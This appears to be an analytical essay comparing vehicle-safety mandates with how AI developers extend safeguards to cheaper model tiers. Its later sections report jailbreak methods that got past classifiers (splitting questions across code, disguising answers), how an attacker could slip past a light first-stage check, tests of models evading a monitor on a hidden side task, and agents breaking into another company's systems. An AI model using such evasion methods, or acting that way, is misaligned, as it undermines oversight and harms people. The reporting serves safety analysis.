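GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by the congressional watchdog, reports an estimated cost for the mandate of $354 million a year, or around $23 per vehicle. Most of that is for software. NHTSA first assumed that new software would be enough, but after comments on its proposal it added the cost of a second sensor (radar) for the 5% of vehicles that lacked the hardware. Dividing the totals gives about $18 of software for every vehicle and roughly $90 of hardware for each vehicle that needs it.

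Carmakers deny that this is a cheap upgrade. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 and called the automatic emergency braking rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at Nelson Mullins.

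On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency is taking comments for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline stands until it adopts the change. It argues that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

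Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group's president, Cathy Chase, points out that the industry already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The second point is weak, because a car can have AEB without meeting the rule. But NHTSA's evidence, which comes from tests of 2025 models, is weak too. Carmakers didn't have to meet the standard in 2025, so the tests show much more about what companies chose to sell than about what they could build by 2029.

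### Crash-test ratings

A government or an insurers' group can also publish test results and let buyers react. NHTSA's rating program, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), began recommending forward collision warning in the 2011 model year and added AEB in the 2018 model year. IIHS runs its own crash tests and gives awards that carmakers use in advertising.

Carmakers seem to respond to crash tests faster than they used to. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) describes an HLDI analysis of two frontal tests. The share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by an average of 2 percentage points a year in the test IIHS introduced in 1995, and by 6 points a year in a harder test from 2012, in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. HLDI's Matt Moore attributes the faster improvement to the growing value of ratings in marketing. That is plausible,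 but IIHS has an interest in the conclusion, and better computer simulation may also have made it easier to redesign a car for a new test.

NHTSA thinks ratings are not enough. It argued in the 2024 rule that only about 70% of vehicles had stability control or rear cameras while those features were part of NCAP. But both features were still spreading when the requirements arrived, and NHTSA (2013) removed stability control from its list of recommended features because the law had made it compulsory. We therefore can't tell from the 70% figure how far the features would have spread without the requirements.

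The argument is stronger for features that protect other people. NHTSA doubted that its experience with other features would carry over to pedestrian detection, because ratings work by influencing buyers and the buyer isn't the one at risk. It now tests for pedestrian protection anyway, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models for 2027, from 10 carmakers, that met the new criteria. These are first-year results, so they can't yet show whether the test changed any designs.

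### The trouble with before-and-after comparisons

Regulators often require a feature once it is common, when it is cheap, familiar and hard to object to. A simple comparison of the years before and after a rule will therefore overstate the rule's effect by including changes that the market produced.

Suppose 60% of new cars have a feature in 2020 and the share is growing by 8 percentage points a year. A rule makes the feature compulsory from 2023. Without the rule, the share would have reached 84% in 2023, so the rule added 16 points that year. Comparing 2020 with 2023 would overstate the effect as 40 points. The rule adds less each year after 2023 because the share would have kept growing without it.

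ConsumerAffairs' *Backup camera mandate linked to sharp drop in child backover deaths* reports that child backover deaths fell by 78% in the years since cameras became compulsory, and attributes the fall to the cameras. But cameras were already standard or optional on 95% of vehicle series in 2016, and only 57% of registered vehicles had one in 2023. If a camera prevents 65% of backover crashes, putting one on 57% of vehicles should cut crashes by about 37% compared with having none. Even with a camera on every vehicle, the cut would be 65%. So either cameras protect children much better than they protect other pedestrians, or something else contributed to the fall.

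It is also possible to underestimate the effect of mandates. Carmakers design cars years in advance, and one that expects a rule may fit the feature early. NHTSA collected carmakers' plans for stability control in 2006, after Congress had ordered the agency in 2005 to address rollover crashes. Some of the 71% that seems due to the market may therefore have been a response to the coming rule. HLDI found that both rear cameras and AEB began to spread faster once the mandate or promise was announced, which fits this explanation.

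Comparing vehicles on either side of a rule's limit avoids part of the problem. The stability control rule covered vehicles only up to 10,000 pounds, and the last vehicles without the feature as standard were pickups heavier than that. Big pickups are unusual in other ways, and stability control may be harder to engineer for them. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if carmakers had ended up with the same cutoff for reasons unrelated to the rule.

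Blind spot monitoring offers another comparison, because it has no US mandate and no industry-wide promise. It reached the market in the mid-2000s, at about the same time as AEB, and NHTSA didn't propose adding it to NCAP until 2022. In 2020, Consumer Reports found that it was standard on the cheapest version of only three of the 15 top-selling models, while AEB with pedestrian detection was standard on 13. Hardware may explain some of the gap, since blind spot monitoring usually needs its own sensors at the back of the car, while pedestrian detection can often use the camera or radar that AEB already has. But the gap is so large that I would be surprised if hardware explained all of it.

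### Countries with no rule

Poorer countries offer a harsher test, because for years their governments required very little and carmakers sold stripped-down versions of familiar cars. In 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity that supports crash testing around the world, published its first Indian results. It had tested five popular small cars without airbags, including the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, the Hyundai i10 and the Volkswagen Polo, and all five got zero stars for adult protection. Volkswagen, which was already selling a safer Polo elsewhere, then stopped selling the version without airbags in India. A version with two airbags earned four stars.

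In 2016 Global NCAP, its Latin American partner Latin NCAP and IIHS crashed a Nissan Tsuru, among the cheapest cars in Mexico, into a Nissan Versa, the cheapest sedan in the United States. The Versa's driver would probably have survived with minor injuries, while the Tsuru, which had no airbags, collapsed around its dummy. Just before the test, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru. Mexico had also adopted new equipment rules earlier that year, so it is hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of regulation.

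Rules did get basic equipment onto the cheapest cars. Brazil required front airbags and antilock brakes on all new cars from 2014, and Volkswagen stopped making its Kombi van because it couldn't readily adapt the 1950s design. India required a driver's airbag in every new car from 2019, along with front and side crash tests, and later required an airbag for the front passenger.

But a car could meet these rules and still be dangerous. In 2017 Latin NCAP gave zero stars to the Chevrolet Onix, then the best-selling car in Latin America. The Onix had the two airbags Brazil required but protected people badly in a side impact. General Motors strengthened the sides, and the car got three stars in a new test. In India, the Maruti Suzuki S-Presso had the compulsory driver's airbag but got zero stars in 2020.

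India later proposed requiring six airbags, postponed the rule and then dropped it in 2023, the year it launched a national rating program. Hyundai made six airbags standard on all its Indian models that October anyway. Carmakers can evidently go further than the law once they have started to compete on safety, but some of the cheapest Indian cars had no airbag until the law required one.

Across these cases, mandates contributed most by extending safety features to the vehicles that carmakers had left until last. In India and Brazil these were the cheapest cars, but in the United States they were often heavy pickups, some of them expensive. Mandates can also raise quality, but only if they include a demanding test, as the 2024 AEB rule does and the early Indian and Brazilian rules did not. The evidence that mandates speed up adoption across the whole market is more mixed, because the US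 rules usually came late.

### The economists' case against early mandates

Some economists think regulators are right to mandate safety features late, or shouldn't mandate them at all. New technology is expensive, and its price usually falls as production grows. If carmakers first sell a feature to the people who want it most, those buyers pay for its development and everyone else gets it later at a lower price. An early mandate makes people pay the high price whether or not they think the feature is worth it. Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston made a version of this argument about airbags in 1995. They found that buyers had become willing to pay for airbags as they learned more about them, and argued that this demand helped explain why carmakers had started to supply them.

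A mandate can also commit carmakers to a design before engineers understand it. US rules required early airbags to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt, so the bags had to inflate with great force. Between 1990 and 2008, airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children and small adults. Nearly 90% of these deaths were in vehicles made before the 1998 model year. Carmakers began to fit less forceful bags in that model year, after NHTSA relaxed its test.

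Two other objections concern behavior. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks, which cancels some or all of the benefit and puts pedestrians in more danger. And if safety equipment makes new cars more expensive, people may keep their older, less safe cars for longer.

These objections are much stronger against a costly new device than against a cheap, familiar one. The AEB rule would add about $23, or 0.05%, to the price of an average new car, which is too little to keep many old cars on the road. NHTSA estimates the benefits at $7.6 billion for each model year's vehicles, using a 3% discount rate, and the costs at $354 million. Even if the true benefits were a tenth of that estimate, they would still be about twice the costs. Peltzman's effect may well exist, but AEB halves front-to-rear crashes, so careless driving has clearly not cancelled out all its benefit.

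A deeper problem with the argument from buyers' choices is that it assumes the buyer gets the benefit and can choose the feature separately. Pedestrians account for about two-thirds of the lives that the AEB rule is expected to save, and they don't choose which cars other people buy. Carmakers have also sold many safety features only in packages with leather seats or a moonroof, so a buyer who turned down the package may still have wanted the safety feature.

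Only the objection about immature designs still matters for AEB. A system tuned to stop for every obstacle at 62 mph might also brake hard for no reason on a highway, and NHTSA has asked for data on this. If the data show a serious problem, a two-year delay could be justified. If they don't, the delay will lead to avoidable deaths. NHTSA estimates that each model year of vehicles that meets the rule will save 362 lives over the vehicles' lifetimes, so delaying the rule by two model years could mean up to 724 more deaths, minus any that carmakers prevent by complying early.

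## Do AI developers protect their cheaper models as well as their flagships?

Anthropic and OpenAI now put most of the same safeguards on their cheaper tiers as on their flagships. They didn't at first, and some of their strongest safeguards still don't extend to their cheapest models. Anthropic's classifiers against help with chemical and biological weapons took 17 months to get from its flagship to its cheapest model. OpenAI took about a year to extend its biology safeguards in the same way. Stability control, rear cameras and automatic emergency braking took 16 or 17 years to spread across new cars.

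Each company, though, adds a safeguard once it judges that a model is capable enough to need it, regardless of the model's price. Cheap models reach that point soon after expensive ones because the cost of any given ability is falling fast.

### Anthropic, from Opus 4 to Haiku 5.5

In May 2025 Anthropic launched a new flagship, Claude Opus 4, with a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic applies these safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, or when the company can't rule out that it has. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

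Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers. Slower, more powerful classifiers search the traffic afterwards for jailbreaks. Anthropic also vets customers who need an exemption and pays up to $26,000 to anyone who reports a jailbreak that works across many questions. In a public test of an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on one question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight questions, after about 50 hours on average. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the test, so they may have been easier to beat.

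Sonnet 4, the mid-priced model of the time, had only the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, got ASL-3 in September 2025, four months after Opus 4 did. Haiku 4.5 came out a month later without ASL-3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 explains that because the model belonged to a smaller class, the company ran only "rule-out" tests to confirm that Haiku didn't need ASL-3. It scored about as well as Sonnet 4 and well below the ASL-3 threshold.

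Haiku 4.5 therefore had to rely much more on its refusal training for weapons questions. That training was good, and the model responded harmlessly to 99.38% of clearly harmful requests, against 99.29% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1. When its answers differed from those of other models, it was usually on scientific topics such as biological or radiological weapons. When testers asked how to synthesize the smallpox virus, Haiku 4.5 gave a list of warnings and then a theoretical outline, while the older Haiku 3.5 had simply refused. Anthropic considered the outline much too vague to be useful. Still, classifiers are meant to catch this kind of lapse, and Haiku 4.5 was the only new Claude model that autumn without the ASL-3 classifiers.

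Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 with the same chemical and biological safeguards as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. On four automated tests of weapons knowledge, Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Sonnet 5 or better, but less well than Opus 5. Anthropic treats it as over the threshold it now calls CB-1.

Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has broader safeguards than Opus 5. Anthropic first used these safeguards on Fable 5, and they also restrict biology research that has legitimate uses but could help someone develop a weapon. Sonnet 5.5 came out the same month with the narrower Opus 5 safeguards, even though it is close to Opus 5.5 in general ability (167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's index). Anthropic chose the narrower set because it estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 at the biology work needed to develop new weapons, and it found that the model struggled with long, open-ended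 research tasks.

These estimates are rough. In its summary for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic rates that model's ability to develop new weapons as equal to or below Opus 5's. In its summary for Haiku 5.5, it rates Haiku "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which implies that Sonnet 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. The discrepancy is small, but the safeguards a model gets depend on rankings like these.

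Anthropic also applied the broader safeguards to Opus 5.5, even though it concluded that the model does not cross the higher threshold, CB-2, which covers help with novel weapons. So a flagship may get extra safeguards as a precaution, while the cheaper tiers get the safeguards their test results require.

### OpenAI, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025 OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family, as High in biology, as it had already treated ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking was this capable and described the decision as precautionary.

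Safeguards for cybersecurity came next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in that area. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's Instant models, which answer everyday chats quickly, to be treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

In July 2026 OpenAI gave all three sizes of GPT-5.6 the same two ratings. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI said this was the first time smaller, faster models had reached High in any category, so OpenAI presumably didn't count GPT-5.5 Instant as a small model. Two months later Luna, the cheapest of the three, was selling for $0.20 per million input tokens, a twentieth of Sol's price (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

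All three models have the two-stage monitor, a fast topic classifier backed by a slower reasoning model. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which Luna lacked at launch. These classifiers pause suspicious answers and give the monitor's first stage a second way to detect sensitive conversations. Without them, a conversation that Luna's topic classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

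It is hard to say how much this matters, because OpenAI gives detection rates only for the monitor as a whole, not for each model. The rating doesn't explain the difference, since Luna is rated High in the same two areas as Sol. One possible reason is that Luna is less capable within the High level. OpenAI says its safeguards are "matched to each model's capabilities", and it names only Sol and Terra when it describes GPT-5.6 finding software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits. Another possible reason is the cost of training a separate set of activation classifiers for Luna.

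The GPT-6 family followed in September 2026, with a new flagship called Astra above Sol and Luna. Sol, the previous flagship, became the mid-priced model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

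OpenAI therefore added a monitor for misaligned behavior to all of Astra's external work that involves using tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". When it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, OpenAI said that it had trained them with methods similar to Astra's and that this had brought Astra's advances in alignment to cheaper models (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). OpenAI is describing its own product, but the explanation is plausible, because a developer that has worked out how to train a model to behave better can use the same method on a smaller one.

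OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol, but not Luna, on November 17. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI has applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both. Their ratings differ only in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, where Astra alone is rated High.

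OpenAI's delays in extending safeguards to its cheaper models seem to be getting shorter. Luna got High-level safeguards for biology 11 months after gpt-5-thinking, and for cybersecurity four months after GPT-5.4 Thinking. A Sol model had Critical-level safeguards by November, less than 11 weeks after Astra. But three intervals from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the last one is for Sol, the mid-priced model, rather than Luna.

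### How the scores compare

Test scores give some idea of how safely each model behaves, which a list of installed safeguards does not show. The table compares scores across the tiers of two recent model families, with results for the older Haiku 4.5 in brackets. All the tests covered the models alone, without classifiers or other outside safeguards.

| Test | Cheapest | Middle | Most capable |
|---|---|---|---|
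| **Anthropic** | **Haiku 5.5** | **Sonnet 5.5** | **Opus 5.5** |
| Refuses harmful coding requests | 84.3% (66.6%) | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Refuses harmful tasks when operating a computer | 82.6% (58.9%) | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts (lower is better) | 7.1% (83.2%) | – | 1.0% |
| **OpenAI, July 2026 (scores from 0 to 1)** | **GPT-5.6 Luna** | **GPT-5.6 Terra** | **GPT-5.6 Sol** |
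| Safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.943 |
| Safe answers to cybersecurity requests from real use | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| Safe replies in long conversations about self-harm | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| Resists prompt injection in searches and function calls | 0.897 | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| Avoids overwriting the user's data | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Avoids overwriting and also completes the task | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

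The cheaper models refuse harmful requests about as well as the expensive ones, and sometimes better. Haiku 5.5 refused more harmful requests than Opus 5.5 on both of Anthropic's tests. The coding test has only 61 harmful requests, so the gap of 3.3 percentage points amounts to two requests, too few to show that Haiku is the safer model. Haiku 5.5 also responded appropriately throughout 99% of simulated conversations about elections when tested through the API, the best result of any recent Claude model in the test.

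OpenAI's results are similar. Luna is within half a percentage point of Sol on the most dangerous biology requests and on real cybersecurity requests, and about five points ahead on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions of Sol and Luna, also scores how well the models follow the company's rules for teenagers. Their scores differ by at most 1.3 percentage points in all six categories.

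The gaps are larger when safety depends on skill. In the overwriting test, evaluators plant changes in a project as if the user had made them, then check whether the model destroys them while doing its task. Luna failed 27% of the time and Sol 17%. A model needs only a well-trained habit to refuse a request for malware, but it has to work carefully over many steps to keep someone else's edits intact, and smaller models are worse at that. Smaller models also make more factual mistakes. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the August version of Sol made around 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult questions. Luna did as well on the medical, legal and financial questions but made only about 30% fewer errors on the other two sets. On a test of questions from clinicians, Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1.

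A free user is therefore about as likely as a paying one to get a refusal when asking for something dangerous, but more likely to get a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Wrong answers are the harm most users are likely to encounter, but they get much less attention in safety policies, which focus on catastrophes.

Lower ability can also make a model safer. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor detecting it. On one test, with the model's reasoning hidden from the monitor, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

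Resistance to prompt injection depends on both training and skill, and when a model came out matters more than its price. A buyer worried about hidden instructions would do better to choose a new cheap model than an old expensive one. Between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, attackers' success rate on the 15-attempt test fell by more than 90%. In another test, in which models operate a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 2.50% of the time against the expensive Fable 5, 2.25% against the mid-priced Sonnet 5, and 0.07% against Fable 5.1, which was released a few months later.

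Haiku 5.5 is still vulnerable to attacks when it operates a computer through the screen. Its attack success rate there was 24.4%, its worst result, compared with 0.2% in coding. Anthropic recommends the model for high-volume work including browser use, which is uncomfortably close to that task.

A cheaper model can also match the flagship's safeguards and still be vulnerable. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked across many cybersecurity requests. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

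### Capability, price and the falling cost of both

At Anthropic, a model's price has little to do with its safeguards. Franzen reports that GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Opus 5.5. That puts Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, well under half the price of Fable 5.1. Yet Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1 because it is about as capable.

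Carmakers had no equivalent rule. A cheap car without AEB hits a pedestrian about as hard as an expensive one without it, so leaving the feature off the base version saved money but put other people at risk. But an AI model that can't give useful help with a weapon is less dangerous without a classifier than one that can. If Anthropic's tests of Haiku 4.5 were right, releasing it without ASL-3 protections added very little risk to the public.

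This defense works only for harms that require unusual ability. A weak model can give terrible advice to a person in crisis, and may be more likely to do so than a strong one. Developers handle such harms mainly through training, which they apply to all their models. Anthropic says it trains every Claude model to recognize distress and point people towards human support.

The rule also doesn't account for scale. Capability thresholds mostly concern what a model could help one person or group do, but a low price also helps attackers. OpenAI's plans for cybersecurity cover small, poorly funded groups that attack large numbers of weakly defended targets in the hope that a few attacks succeed. Such a group might well choose a good enough model over an excellent one that costs twenty times as much. So there is a case for giving Luna stronger cybersecurity safeguards than its ability alone would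 justify.

Cheap models don't stay below the thresholds for long. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a price falls to a tenth of its starting point in about 11 months and to a twentieth in 14 months. The cheapest tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI cost about a tenth and a twentieth as much as their flagships, so we should expect a cheaper tier to match a flagship's present abilities, and to need the same safeguards, in roughly a year.

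The actual delays for biology safeguards, 11 months at OpenAI and 17 at Anthropic, fit this reasonably well. Some of the match is probably luck, since the rate at which costs fall varies a lot between tests. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold. Nobody has published a similar cost curve for help with weapons.

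Like a mandate, a threshold takes the decision about a particular model away from the sales department. But the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. A company that wanted to sell a cheap model without paying to run classifiers on it would have a reason to find that the model fell just short of the threshold. Haiku 4.5 doesn't look like such a case, because Anthropic published its reasoning and put the safeguards on the next Haiku. Still, an outsider would find it difficult to tell whether a borderline judgment was honest.

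The evidence for this pattern comes from just two companies. Google and xAI also sell models in this price range. Franzen lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at a temporary $0.75 per million input tokens and Grok 4.7 at $2 for shorter prompts. Google's Frontier Safety Framework ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, so in principle a Flash model should get them on the same terms as a larger Gemini. But this policy doesn't establish which classifiers run on Flash, and the evidence doesn't justify assuming that Google's or xAI's cheap models are as well protected as Haiku or Luna.

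### Do cheaper models get lighter tests?

If developers match safeguards to a model's capability, those safeguards can be no more reliable than the tests that measure it, and cheaper models often get fewer tests. Anthropic used only automated tests to measure Haiku 5.5's weapons-related ability. It skipped the tests that use human experts and participants because, it said, the model isn't at the frontier. For Sonnet 5.5, it reasoned that since Opus 5.5 had not crossed the higher thresholds, a model that was less capable on most tests could not have crossed them either.

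The argument is sound if one model is better than another at everything relevant, but models have uneven abilities. The smaller Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. This probably wasn't dangerous, because it couldn't use those predictions to design new sequences. Human experts can also find things that automated tests miss. When they examined Opus 5.5, they found scientific errors that users without expertise didn't notice, which counted as evidence that the model was less dangerous than its scores suggested.

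Light testing was riskier for Haiku 4.5 than for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic already treated Haiku 5.5 as over the first threshold, so a testing mistake could have led it to omit only the broader safeguards. It left ASL-3 off Haiku 4.5 altogether on the basis of automated tests. If the safeguards cost nothing to run, it would have been cheaper to test lightly and add them anyway.

OpenAI ran its standard tests of refusals, prompt injection and health advice on all three GPT-5.6 models, but it did some of its more thorough testing only on Sol. To forecast how often a new model would break its content rules, the company had Sol write new final replies to real ChatGPT conversations. It also tested, only on Sol, whether a monitor could detect bad behavior by reading the model's reasoning. When its automated attackers found a jailbreak that worked across many requests, OpenAI measured the effect using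 Sol, and the success rate on hacking tasks fell from 10% to zero after fixes.

Testing the flagship more heavily makes some sense for jailbreaks, which do the most harm on the most capable model. It makes less sense for forecasting everyday behavior, because the model with lighter testing may well be the one that most people use. In the August update, Plus and Pro subscribers got the new Sol, while users on the free and low-cost Go plans got a new default model, evidently Luna, the only other model in the report. Free users greatly outnumber subscribers. Yet even that report gives a prompt injection score for Sol but only a statement that Luna performs on par with earlier models.

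By autumn OpenAI was publishing more about its cheaper models. On September 22, the day GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out, it added an appendix on them to the Astra report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, covers jailbreaks spread over several messages, obedience to restrictions and deception of users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum on Luna dated October 29, so Luna, the cheapest model in the range, featured in three safety publications in under six weeks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the mid-priced GPT-6.1 Terra takes a forbidden shortcut when it gets stuck on a difficult hacking problem. OpenAI introduced such tests after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, and now runs them on models that cost far less than the flagship.

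## What does a safeguard cost, and does it survive when a model is made cheaper?

The cost of computing may be one reason OpenAI launched Luna without the activation classifiers it gave Sol and Terra. In early 2025, Anthropic's classifiers added almost a quarter to the computing needed to run the model they guarded. A year later, the company had cut this to about 1% for one of its large models. The same check still takes a larger share of a small model's computing, but the added cost is now too low to be a good reason on its own for leaving it out.

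Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of each query because it is part of the model. But the steps that make a model cheaper can weaken that training. The damage ranges from none to severe, and the usual quality tests don't show how bad it is.

### Paying once and paying per query

A developer pays once for research, training data and red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system). Every query then adds computing costs for any checks and any extra reasoning by the model. The safeguard also wrongly blocks some harmless requests for as long as it is in use.

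*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of cost for Anthropic's first system. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The team had a model write training examples from this list, then varied them by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent over 3,000 hours on it and earned $95,000 in total. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

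An improved version used classifiers built from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones.

One-off costs matter less when a model handles more queries. The $95,000 in prize money, which was only part of the one-off cost, comes to about a hundredth of a cent per query over a billion queries. Over 10 million queries, it comes to almost a cent per query, which can be more than a small model costs to run. A large developer can therefore afford to protect even a very cheap model, while a small developer may struggle to protect any.

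The cost of extra reasoning, by contrast, scales with the model's own price. If a model writes 200 more tokens while deciding whether to help, they cost one cent at Fable 5.1's output price and a tenth of a cent at Haiku 4.5's launch price, which is the same share of the bill.

### How a light first check saves money

Attackers found two ways around the first classifiers, which read requests and answers separately. They could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code, or have the model disguise its answer, for example by writing "food flavorings" for chemicals. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it more than halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more computation than the older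 design.

To bring the cost down, Anthropic split the work between two classifiers, much as OpenAI does in its two-stage monitor. A light one checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a heavier, more accurate one, which can block them. Because the light classifier can't block anything itself, the developer can set it to flag even mildly suspicious exchanges. A false alarm at this stage uses a little more computing but doesn't annoy a customer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 program for spotting objects in images.

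Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost for harmless traffic as a formula:

total cost = cost of light check + (share of traffic passed on × cost of heavy check)

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the light check used about a third as much computing as the heavy one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computing needed to run the heavy check on all traffic, a saving of more than half. Newer models and better engineering reduced computing further, and the whole system used 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

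The light check now made up about 77% of the remaining computation, so Anthropic replaced it with a probe, a very simple kind of activation classifier. A probe needs far less computation because it reuses work the guarded model has already done. A probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. Anthropic's probe passed 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the system then combined the two scores.

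| Anthropic's system | Computing used (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Light classifier, then heavy | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then heavy classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, and the saving relative to the older design is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports an 87% drop in wrongful refusals from the 0.38% figure of early 2025, but the drop from the 0.073% in the table is only about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less often.

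Splitting the work between a light check and a heavy one creates a new weak point, because an attacker who fools the light check never reaches the heavy one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised this worry about their own early probes, which nobody had yet attacked directly. Red-teamers later spent about 1,700 hours on the finished system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. This is reassuring, but one discovery is too few to show that the probe made the system harder to break than the previous version.

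### The same check on an expensive model and a cheap one

The 1% figure is for a large model, and the share would be higher for a small one. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a thousand queries cost $20 to run on a flagship and $1 on a cheaper tier. On either model, a heavy classifier adds $0.50 per thousand queries and a light one adds $0.15, while a probe adds 0.1% of the model's own cost.

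| Check | Cost on the flagship | Share of $20 | Cost on the cheaper tier | Share of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy classifier on every query | $0.50 | 2.5% | $0.50 | 50% |
| Light classifier, then heavy on 10% | $0.20 | 1% | $0.20 | 20% |
| Probe, then heavy on 5% | $0.045 | 0.2% | $0.026 | 2.6% |

Applying the heavy classifier to every query raises the cheaper tier's running cost by half, which would matter to a company in a price war. With the probe, the increase is 2.6%. Nearly all of that comes from running the heavy classifier on the queries the probe passes to it, because the probe itself shrinks with the model.

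Anthropic's real system should behave similarly. Its second classifier is built from Haiku 4.5. If that classifier guarded Haiku 4.5 itself, and checking an exchange cost as much as writing it, then checking 5.5% of traffic would add about 5.5% to the cost. That is several times the share on Opus 4, but far below the 23.7% that Anthropic called viable in 2025.

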